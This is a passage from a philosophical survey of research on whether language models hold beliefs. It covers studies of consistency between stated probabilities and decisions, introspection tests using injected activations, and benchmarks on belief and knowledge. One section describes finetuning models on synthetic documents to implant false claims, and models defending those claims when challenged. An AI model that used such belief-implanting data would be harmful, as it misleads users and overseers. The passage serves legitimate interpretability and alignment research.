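and the model's confidence should still be about 0.90. Now suppose it sees an official count reporting that the amendment failed, and that such a report is a thousand times as likely if it did fail. Starting again from 19 to 1, the odds fall to 0.019 to 1, and its confidence should be about 0.02. A believer with these figures would keep the claim in the first case and drop it in the second. A stubborn model would keep it in both, and one that merely wanted to agree with the user would drop it in both.

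The debates were mostly challenges of the first sort. In the published Kansas debate, the opponent argues mainly that a four-point majority is too narrow to cause such sudden legal change. This argument is weak, so the finetuned model is justified in resisting it, though it praises the opponent's "meticulous analysis". Longer reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B, finetuned to accept that cakes should bake at 450°F, noted that 350°F is common advice and then settled on 450°F. Across the claims tested, models changed sides while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training may not have taught these models to question what they already accept.

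The finetuned models gave up their implanted claims much more often when a web search tool appeared to return a detailed account of the truth. The researchers also gave the original model search results that supported the false claim. For most kinds of claim, it moved towards the falsehood about as far as the finetuned models had moved towards the truth. So apparent evidence shifted the models away from implanted claims about as easily as from ordinary knowledge, although this may reflect how easily search results sway a model more than how well it weighs them.

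Other results do look like stubbornness. When the researchers pointed out well-established facts that conflicted with an implanted claim, the finetuned models often replied that the matter required a nuanced understanding, and accepted both the facts and the claim. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's conversations, the tag gives 1998 as the year Netflix began, which is a year too late. The model calls the statement accurate three times and finally denies that any authoritative reference contradicts it. This counts as a success in the pushback score. Such responses don't show that the model lacks a belief, since people defend their beliefs in much the same way, but a higher score need not mean a deeper belief.

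The way the models acquired these claims is a more serious difficulty. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The models could easily recognise this warning when asked about it, but it weakened their acceptance of only the most egregious claims. Attributing the documents to famous institutions, or removing all signs of authority, also made no difference. Consistency between the documents and the plausibility of the claim did matter, so training was sensitive to some things that bear on truth. But a person who read such a warning on every page would not normally end up believing what the pages said. A dispositionalist can set this aside, because on that view only how the model now acts and reasons matters. Anyone who thinks that a belief must respond to evidence when it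 forms, and not only afterwards, has a good reason not to call these states beliefs.

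## Predicting a model's decisions from a single degree of belief

A dispositionalist can learn much about a model's beliefs without looking inside it, by checking whether its answers and choices fit together. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease will give a high probability when asked, will order a test, and would accept a bet on the result at good odds. If she did only one of these things, her colleagues might wonder what she really thought. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models' answers and choices fit together in the same way. For each patient, they looked for a single number, the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, from which an observer could predict the model's answers and decisions about that patient.

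### Sixteen questions about each case

The cases come from three domains, with 500 from each. In the first, a model reads a short patient profile, with facts such as age, sex and body mass index, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to identify the werewolves among them, and the unknown is whether one named player is a werewolf. In the third, the cases are social-science experiments, and the unknown is whether people in condition A had a higher average outcome than those in condition B.

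The model answers sixteen prompts about each case. In three, it judges how likely it is that, for example, the patient has the disease, by giving a number, choosing a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely", or picking a range. In one, it makes a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the other twelve, it makes a decision given a probability threshold, a bet, or the relative costs of mistakes. With a threshold, the model is told to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least, say, one third. With the equivalent bet, it gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not, provided it takes the bet. With the equivalent costs, missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one.

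All three framings call for the same choice. If the probability of disease is z, the expected gain from accepting the bet is

2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1,

which is positive only if z is above 1/3, and the costs of screening and not screening balance at the same point. Smolin and Wilder also used 4, 9 and 19 in place of 2, which lowers the threshold to 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

They treat z as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that they infer from the model's responses. Their statistical model assumes that the probability the model states equals z on average, and that the model becomes more likely to act (to screen the patient, say) as z rises. In the main analysis, each decision prompt has its own fitted curve. For the hardest tests, one rule covers all three framings:

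logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)].

Here τ is the threshold that the prompt implies, and the logit of a probability x is the logarithm of its odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). The parameter α measures the model's general readiness to act, and β measures how sharply its choices change around the threshold.

Suppose that z = 0.6, τ = 1/3, α = 0 and β = 3. The odds for z are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the odds for τ are 0.5, so the first are three times the second. Multiplying a logarithm by 3 cubes the number inside it, so the odds that the model acts are 3³ = 27 to 1, and

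Pr(act) = 27/28 ≈ 0.96.

With β = 1, the probability would be only 0.75. With a very large β, the model almost always acts when z is above the threshold and almost never acts when z is below it.

### How much one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases for testing. For each of these, they inferred z from the three reports of likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions to predict the reports. One of their measures was concordance. For example, if the model chose to screen one patient and not another, the pair counts as correct when the prediction is higher for the screened patient. Guessing would get half the pairs right.

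Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable of the nine models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, and much lower for the weakest. In harder tests, the researchers fitted the rule to two of the three framings, or two of the three domains, and used it to predict decisions in the third. For example, they used a rule fitted to decisions about werewolves and social-science experiments to predict decisions about kidney disease. The predictions stayed highly accurate for the most capable models but became much less accurate for the others.

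Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions. This is not very surprising, because all sixteen prompts about a case concern the same yes-or-no question. A model might represent much more about a patient that these prompts would not reveal.

The probability that a model states was a good measure of z. Suppose that the other responses together predict a decision with a concordance of 0.90, and the stated probability alone does so with 0.86. Chance is 0.50, so the stated probability achieves 0.36/0.40, or 90 per cent, of the other responses' improvement over chance. In the best models, the actual share was above 90 per cent, and in weak models it was considerably lower.

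Weaker models also responded differently to equivalent framings, and often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on a stated threshold. Suppose such a model has z = 0.4 for a patient, with α = 0 and β = 3. If the prompt sets the threshold at one third, the odds that the model acts are (0.667/0.5)³ = 64/27, a probability of 0.70. If it treats the equivalent bet as though the threshold were one half, the odds are (0.667/1)³ = 8/27, a probability of 0.23. An observer who has learned how the model treats bets can predict both choices from the same z, even though the choices look contradictory. Smolin and Wilder therefore think that even some of the weaker models are usefully described as having degrees of belief, though perhaps not held directly as probabilities. The framings made little difference to GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted.

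### Models that bet against their own predictions

Earlier research had found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured how confident a model was about a future event, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Then they showed it the odds from a prediction market and asked it to bet. No model chose the side that its confidence favoured more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT-4o models bet against their own confidence more often than not.

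In one of the two experiments that did not involve betting, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model would search more often when its confidence was low and stand by its answer more often when its confidence was high. Most models were moderately consistent, but some models' use of the tool was almost unrelated to their confidence. When challenged, GPT-4o and its smaller version were the most consistent, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models. Good calibration was only weakly correlated with consistency, averaging 0.17 across the experiments, though this figure is very uncertain because there were only seven models.

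Pal and colleagues consider two explanations and think both may be partly right. Their ways of measuring confidence may miss whatever the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure.

A third possible explanation for the betting results is that the models had a steady degree of belief but bet badly. Suppose a model thinks an event is 60 per cent likely and the market puts it at 80 per cent. A dollar on "yes" pays $1.25 if the event happens, so by the model's own estimate it returns 0.6 × $1.25 = $0.75 on average. A dollar on "no" pays $5 if the event doesn't happen, so it returns 0.4 × $5 = $2. The model should bet on "no", even though it thinks "yes" is more likely. If it backed the likelier outcome instead, it would appear to contradict itself. Pal and colleagues had checked that most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, but this check would not reveal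 the mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. Their instruction to bet in line with one's beliefs might even encourage the mistake. Bad betting cannot explain the trivia results, because all the model had to do there was search when it was unsure.

A model can also act on something that its stated probability leaves out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, also co-written by Wilder, tests for this in medical diagnosis. For example, a model might give each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of having a disease. If 30 of them have it, the figure is perfectly calibrated. But if 20 of the 40 patients the model diagnoses have the disease, compared with only 10 of the 60 it clears, its decisions reflect some difference between the patients that its stated probability does not.

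All sixteen combinations of four models and four diagnostic tasks failed this test, but some failures were small. The paper measures how much using the model's decision as well as its stated probability improves predictions of who is ill. Including the decision reduced prediction error by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. A second test checks whether a model's choices shift steadily towards one kind of action as its stated probability rises. Nine combinations clearly passed, and one clearly failed.

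The paper proves that if a system passes both tests perfectly, its behaviour in the task is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational agent who really believes the stated probabilities. The proof's only assumption about the system's preferences is that they concern the outcome and not the description of the patient. But passing shows only that the reported belief could be real, because a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

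Smolin and Wilder ran a version of the first test using z instead of the stated probability, and found only small violations in capable models. Their version is probably easier to pass, because they inferred z from all sixteen responses, including the decision under test. The two results are compatible if a stated probability is a good but imperfect measurement of whatever guides the model's decisions.

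Models seem worse at reporting why they chose something. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for safety and 1.2 for efficacy, and drug A is two levels safer than drug B but one level less effective. Safety then contributes 1.6 in favour of A and efficacy 1.2 against it, so the model should lean towards A because of safety.

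Such weights correctly predicted 80 per cent of choices in new problems. But when a model named the attribute that had mattered most, its answer matched the weights only 61 per cent of the time. Some of these disagreements involved two attributes that mattered almost equally, but in others the model seems to have named the wrong one. When the two answers differed, removing the attribute indicated by the weights changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36 per cent.

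Freedman and Toni describe this as a weak form of "superficial belief" that applies only to a particular kind of decision. But "belief" may be the wrong word, because a model that gives more weight to safety than to durability has shown something closer to a preference. Smolin and Wilder's design separates the two better. It changes the payoffs while keeping the unknown fact the same, which makes it harder to confuse a preference for screening patients with a belief that they are ill.

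Pal and colleagues' results may differ from Smolin and Wilder's largely because models have improved. Most of the models in the earlier study were weaker, and Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models are generally more coherent. But Smolin and Wilder did not give models a tool or challenge the models' answers, so their results do not show that newer models would pass those tests. They also say that their method has not yet been tried beyond single decisions.

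### Which theories would call this belief

These results are most directly useful to interpretationists, who hold that belief consists in successful prediction. But Wilder points out in a blog post that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that any behaviour would make sense given sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires. The observer must therefore make the prediction by assuming that the system's beliefs and choices are related roughly as a rational agent's would be. Smolin and Wilder build in this assumption by requiring the model to become more likely to act as z rises.

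A hospital's risk calculator would also meet that requirement. It might add up points for age, diabetes and blood pressure, convert the total into a probability, and recommend screening above a threshold the doctor sets. That probability would predict its recommendations better than z predicts any language model's. An interpretationist could accept that the calculator has a very limited sort of belief, as some have done for thermostats. Or she could reply that a single language model meets the requirement for kidneys, werewolves and survey experiments, and that attributing beliefs is useful only for systems with that range. The second response seems better, but it implies that high concordance in one domain doesn't measure how fully a system has beliefs.

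Superficialism is the view most open to models having beliefs. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* defines it as the view that whether something believes p depends entirely on readily observed facts about it, and not on its deeper structure. On a purely behavioural version, even an object made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted like a person who believes this. Schwitzgebel grants that no such object is physically possible, but the example shows that the view doesn't require internal representations. On this version, behaviour like that of the capable models could suffice for belief if it were broad and stable enough.

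Schwitzgebel's version requires more, because he counts conscious experiences as part of the surface. Something that behaved like a believer but experienced nothing would be at best an in-between case. He proposes the term belief* for the behavioural part alone. A language model has a belief* that p if it consistently says p when asked, relies on p when p is relevant to something else, rarely denies p or claims ignorance, draws the obvious conclusions from p, and continues to do all this unless it encounters new evidence. He expects people to drop the asterisk because it is awkward to pronounce, so that "belief" will gradually come to mean belief*.

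In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought language models did not generally meet these conditions. He had asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one reply, it answered iron, gave the right atomic number, called that element iron again, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought models did much better with common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the best models are now fairly consistent even about unsettled questions, such as whether a particular patient is ill.

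Their results provide little evidence about his last condition, since nobody argued with the models between prompts. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) examines how well models keep to factual commitments under conversational pressure, and Schwitzgebel cites it as a reason for caution even about common knowledge. According to the supplement to one version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted manipulation in all five domains tested. This is evidence of belief* in those models, though other kinds of pressure might still change their answers.

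For a representationalist, none of this settles whether models have beliefs, because z is a number that Smolin and Wilder calculated from the outside.

### The program that brought its queen out early

In the 1970s, Dennett described a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent who accepted it could expect to chase that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none with content like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency came from the way its parts worked together. It could have arisen from a scoring rule that rewarded pieces for attacking many squares, since a queen attacks more squares once it is out.

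Dennett's example shows that an attribution can predict behaviour very well without corresponding to any one state inside the system. Similarly, a model's responses could vary as if they depended on a single number, z, even if no part of the model stored that number.

The program had only one habit to explain, whereas z predicts sixteen different responses, so something must be making them agree. It need not be an inner state that persists from one prompt to the next. All sixteen prompts about a patient include the same profile, and a model that evaluated the profile afresh each time would give responses that fit together. The model is also instructed to write out its reasoning before it answers. In each reply, it might write that the risk is about 25 per cent and then compare this figure with the threshold. The number would then be in the text, and the model would have to represent it only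 long enough to use it.

Wilder mentions some mathematical results that might help the representationalist. Savage's theorem shows that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility according to some set of probabilities. This doesn't answer Dennett's point, because the theorem only describes how the agent acts. Other theorems go further and show that an agent that performs well enough across sufficiently varied environments and goals must internally track certain features of how its environment works. They make it more plausible that very capable models have internal representations of the world. But these theorems assume much more variety than three sets of yes-or-no questions provide, and they would not show where in the network the representation is.

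Behavioural results could help researchers look for it. Smolin and Wilder suggest that their method can precisely specify the behaviour whose mechanism researchers want to find, and Friedman and Duede also want interpretability research to start from behaviour. For example, researchers could train a probe to predict z from a model's activations. Earlier probes were trained on statements labelled true or false, so they could end up detecting whether a statement is accepted in reliable texts. Here the labels would come from the model's own choices, including its mistakes. If a model were wrongly confident that a healthy patient was ill, a good probe would have to give a high reading.

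The researchers could then replace the component that the probe reads with its value from a run on another patient's case. If this changed the stated probability, the bets and the screening decisions together, as a change in z would, that would be good evidence that the model uses a representation of how likely the disease is. If it changed only the stated probability, the probe would have found something more like the model's choice of words.

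### Model, instance or persona

So far we have treated "the model" as the thing that believes, but there are other candidates. Philosophers including David Chalmers, Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin have discussed which entity we should credit with mental states when we talk to a language model. It could be the weights, a single instance, or something in between, such as the model while it plays a certain persona.

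Smolin and Wilder compared the first two with a branching experiment. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 thirty cases from each domain and had each model reason about every case five times, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times from the end of each piece of reasoning. If the weights alone fixed the model's degree of belief, its answers would not depend on which piece of reasoning they followed.

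About half of the variation in the answers to a given case was due to the reasoning they followed. Suppose there are two branches of reasoning, with answers of 0.2 and 0.4 in the first and 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. The branch averages are 0.3 and 0.5, each 0.1 from the overall average of 0.4, and each answer is 0.1 from its branch's average. The variance between branches and the variance within them are therefore both 0.01, so the branches account for half of the total.

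This share does not measure how large the differences are, since half of a tiny variation is also tiny. A second experiment better indicates whether they matter. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from responses in one branch and used it to predict responses in either the same branch or a different branch of the same case. Predictions across branches were clearly better than chance, so instances with the same weights tend to have similar degrees of belief. Predictions within a branch were usually better, sometimes much better. Neither model was among the strongest they studied, and the branches might agree more in more capable models.

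The results suggest that both levels, the weights and the individual instance, are useful. The weights give a model a tendency to think that a certain patient is probably ill, and one instance may then reason its way to greater confidence than another without any new evidence. A person's confidence can also change in this way when she thinks about a difficult case on two different mornings. But she remembers the first morning and can notice that she has changed her mind, whereas separate instances have no access to each other's reasoning unless someone puts it into their context windows.

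Personas make the question harder. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. In one of their examples, a game of twenty questions, a model may generate the claim that it has thought of an object without having settled on one, whereas a person who says this normally has a particular object in mind. If the user returns to the same point in the game and asks for the answer again, the model may produce a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. In such a case the character claims to have something in mind, but perhaps nothing in the model corresponds to the claim.

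Wilder raises the same problem for belief. If different prompts produce personas that act in incompatible ways, we could treat the model as a platform running several agents, each with its own beliefs. We could also look for a single agent underlying the personas, but then their conflicts might show that this agent is incoherent or has no beliefs at all. Chalmers, who tolerates more inconsistency, thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough for us to ascribe what he calls quasi-beliefs. Like beliefs*, these depend on how well a system can be interpreted as believing something.

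Smolin and Wilder's method could separate two effects a persona might have, though they did not vary the persona themselves. Suppose a prompt tells a model to play an anxious doctor, and the model starts screening more patients. If the character dreads missing a case, the model's threshold for screening should fall while the probabilities it states stay the same. If the character thinks kidney disease is very common, z should rise, and the stated probabilities and bets should change too. Only the second result would be a reason to say that the anxious doctor believes something that the model without the persona does not.

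For the date of Elizabeth's death, the choice between these candidates makes little difference, because a capable model will give the same answer in nearly every branch and in most roles. The sixteen prompts would also be of little use, since a model that is almost certain should accept all the bets. The choice matters most when the evidence is mixed. Someone who reads one conversation about a patient and reports that "the model believes she is ill" may be describing a view that the same weights would not produce in another round of reasoning about her.

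## A model's statements about what it knows

When a model says "I know that Elizabeth I died in 1603", it makes a claim about itself. Even if the claim is true, the words "I know" may have nothing to do with the model's internal state, because its training text is full of people who say such things about famous dates. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because developers trained it to say so, without having examined its own architecture.

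Lindsey sets four conditions for a self-report to demonstrate introspection. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a correspondingly different report. The influence of the state on the report must be internal, so the model cannot infer the state from its own earlier output. Finally, the model must register the state as its own before describing it. To illustrate this last condition, Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the next word is "love". The report is accurate and grounded, but the model had not recognised the state as its own before describing it.

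Early work mostly tested whether models' statements about what they know were accurate. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that their answers were right. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. The models did fairly well, though their predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of question. But a model could make such predictions just by learning which questions are usually hard. To find out whether a report is grounded in the model's own knowledge, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the report changes.

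### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They tested Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact they asked about wrong.

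Some features were active almost exclusively on known names of all four types, and others on unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then changed these features while the chat version of the smaller Gemma model answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model nearly always declined to answer, for example by saying that it lacked the information. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. These changes were large, about twice the size of the activations, so they show only that the features can affect refusals. Refusals also fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer write to the unknown-name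 feature's direction, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on that feature. The effects were smaller in the two larger models they tested.

A model's statement that it doesn't know something can therefore depend on an internal state, but that state concerns the name, not any particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, and it declined to answer. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it made up facts about him. The model now had the internal sign of a familiar name, but it could not have stored any facts about him.

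This may also happen without any intervention. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer unless features for known names suppress the refusal. Suppose a model was trained on a lot of text about a novelist but never learned where she was born. Her familiar name could suppress the refusal, and the model would then produce a plausible town. If it added "I know where she was born", that report might be grounded in a real internal state and still be false. The Gemma study would also label her as known, since two correct facts about her books would be enough.

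### Reporting an injected concept

Lindsey tested introspection more directly by putting a concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed. For example, he recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a direction for "dust". He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and named the right one.

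At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Suppose that half of 200 trials include an injection, and treat every failure as a denial. The model would then report 20 injected thoughts, all of them real, and deny the other 180. Of those denials, 80 would be wrong, so the chance that a denial hides an injection is

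80/180 ≈ 0.44,

hardly lower than the 0.50 we started with. On this test, a positive report is good evidence and a denial is almost worthless. In one case the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm, when the injected concept was "ocean".

The same injections did not increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no, which suggests that they had not just made the model more inclined to say yes. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because this gave it an opportunity to mention the concept. The prompt for this test invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

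It is easier to show that a model notices an injection than that it can identify the content. When Lindsey injected the reverse of a concept's direction, the model noticed about as often as with ordinary concepts, but the words it gave, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) claims that this separation holds generally. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports the related objection that models which reproduce the effect cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to their input. They may just be detecting that something is odd. The effect also depends on the prompt. In the same paper, a document about introspection helped Qwen 32B but reduced Llama 70B's accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent.

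In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers inserted the word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. The model then said the word was an accident. But when they also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of its intentions depended on an earlier internal state, but the researchers had supplied both that state and the word.

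### From soccer to rugby

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), studies which internal representations a model can report. It uses the Jacobian lens, which gives a direction in the activations for each word. Sutradhar and Roger used the same lens to look for signs of doubt.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer component of the activations with a rugby component of equal size, the model said it had thought of rugby. The lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model says, which makes this result less surprising. The model may also have settled on a sport only when it had to name one, as in Shanahan's game of twenty questions.

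A second experiment distinguishes the model's report from a general tendency to say the injected word. The researchers injected the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading the user's message, and they wrote the start of its reply, which claimed that it had detected a thought. The model said "lightning" only where the sentence called for the name of the thought. It named the injected concept in most trials. Because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the experiment tests whether the model can identify a concept but not whether it notices one unaided.

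Most of what a model represents about a concept seems to have little effect on such reports. Gurnee and colleagues obtained directions for whole concepts, using a method similar to Lindsey's, and split each into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5 per cent.

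A model can also use information that is not currently in this reportable form. When the model continued a passage about past events, it used the past tense correctly, but the word "past" did not appear in the lens. The word did appear as the model read the same passage if the researchers had first asked when the events took place. A probe may therefore find information that the model uses but would not mention.

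### Reporting which answer is stronger

Dust and rugby are concepts, and a person can't know or believe a concept the way they know that Elizabeth died in 1603. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied competing answers to a question, which are closer to propositions. For example, they told a model that, according to an encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York, then asked it for the capital.

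They measured how strongly the model represented each answer while it reasoned. They copied its activations into a separate prompt that asked for a description of them, then checked whether the description mentioned Paris or New York. An answer's dominance is the share of positions and layers from which it could be recovered this way. If dominance is 0.5 for Paris and 0.2 for New York, the difference is 0.3 in favour of Paris. The table shows the median difference for factual questions, where a positive number means the true answer was more dominant.

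| Prompt | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Wrong answer mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Wrong answer asserted | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Wrong answer attributed to an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Wrong answer attributed to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |

The source of a claim therefore affected how strongly the models represented it. The researchers also injected activations that carried the answer a model had not chosen. On factual questions, this moved the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent by chance. A case counted as a success even if the model's final answer stayed the same, so these figures don't measure how often the models changed their answers.

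To test self-report, the researchers gave each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one of the answers had been, without explaining what the labels meant. They then asked the model to label new questions. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42 to 48 per cent of the time and Llama 46 to 54 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance. This result alone is weak evidence of introspection. The table shows that a prompt's wording affects dominance, so a model might have learned to give a high label whenever a question cited an encyclopedia.

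The researchers therefore kept the text the same and injected activations that carried the wrong answer. Gemma labelled that answer's dominance as high for 47 per cent of factual questions, up from 17 per cent, and as low for 20 per cent, down from 54 per cent. A cue in the wording cannot explain this change. In Llama, the labels shifted on factual questions but not on a second task about what pronouns refer to. The results support a limited kind of grounded report, though the model was predicting a number from examples, not describing its beliefs in its own words.

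None of these experiments tested whether a model's claim to know a fact depends on its representation of that fact. Researchers could test this by asking a model whether it knows when Elizabeth I died, and replacing its internal representation of 1603 with 1610 without changing its recognition of her name. If the model still claimed to know and answered 1610, its claim would depend on the familiarity of her name or on having some date available. The model should become less sure if its claim depends on how well the date fits other facts it has stored, such as the year James I succeeded her.

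### "Do I believe that?"

A model's claim to know or believe something is also easier to interpret if we know whether the model uses these verbs as people do. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions across 13 tasks that tests how models handle facts, knowledge and belief. In one task, a user says, "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is yes whether p is true or false.

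The 2025 version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models. GPT-4o was 98.2 per cent accurate when the user's belief was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. Models did better with other people's false beliefs than with the user's. In the 2024 version, their average accuracy was 80.7 per cent for a third person's false beliefs and 54.4 per cent for the user's.

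A model that answers "no" may be responding to the false claim inside the sentence, so its answer does not necessarily show that it fails to understand what a belief is. "No" would be the right answer if the verb were "know", which applies only to truths.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open models, including some from the recent Qwen 3.5 family. They replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap was 49 points for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

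Fact-checking explains the reversal well. If a user says she seriously doubts something true, a model that checks the claim will find her doubt mistaken and may deny that she has it. The figure for "vaguely remember" is harder to interpret. Remembering that something happened arguably requires that it did happen, so some of the models' "no" answers may be correct. This does not apply to "am certain", since people can be certain of falsehoods.

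The models' written reasoning also fits the explanation. Their accuracy on false claims was 25 per cent when they checked the facts in their reasoning and 76 per cent when they did not. Nguyen and Salim then added instructions that required, allowed or forbade fact-checking. The table gives the average accuracy on false claims.

| Expression | No added instruction | Required | Allowed | Forbidden |
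|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 57% | 81% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 39% | 62% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 59% | 82% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 72% | 81% |

This is good evidence that the models can often report a user's belief but answer a different question by default. The scores may overstate this ability, because the right answer is always yes and an instruction that only made models more likely to agree would also raise them. Questions with the answer no, such as "I believe that p. Do I not believe that p?", would help to rule this out, and Nguyen and Salim suggest them for later work. They also tried reducing the models' attention to the claim while answering, which clearly helped only Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy on false claims rose from 59 to 71 per cent, while its accuracy in judging whether those claims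 were true fell only from 83 to 80 per cent.

In other respects, models respond to verbs like "think" much as people do. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that both people and models are more likely to attribute a false belief to a character when a story says "John thinks" than when it only describes where John looks. The size of this effect in people fell within the range found across 41 open models. But people were more sensitive than the models to what a character could have known. Models may therefore have learned some of how people use "thinks" from the statistics of text, which would not show that a model's own "I think" describes its internal state.

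### Representing someone else's belief

A model that reads "I believe that Elizabeth died in 1601" should be able to represent both that the user believes this and that it is false. KaBLE measures whether the model can report the user's belief even though it is false. The opposite mistake is to accept the false date because the user believes it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) tested how 16 models respond to different ways of expressing a belief in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They found that some wordings persuade models more consistently than others, and that larger and instruction-tuned models tend to follow the user less than smaller and base models do.

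Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) found that a model's activations can carry information about what another person believes separately from the facts. In one of their stories, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk when she isn't looking. The researchers trained probes on Mistral 7B's activations to read whether "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" was true from Noor's point of view and whether it was true in the story. Many attention heads carried information about what was true in the story, but only a small group in the middle layers carried information about the character's belief, which the probes read with over 80 per cent accuracy.

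Mistral was right only 33 per cent of the time when predicting what a character with a false belief would think. The researchers then steered it along a direction for statements that are true from the character's point of view but false in the story. This raised accuracy to 66 per cent, but lowered it from 95 to 85 per cent when the character's belief was true. Steering along random directions made almost no difference. The model's answers about Noor can therefore depend on a representation of her view. Zhu and colleagues describe the other representation as the model's own belief, but it may represent only what is true in the story.

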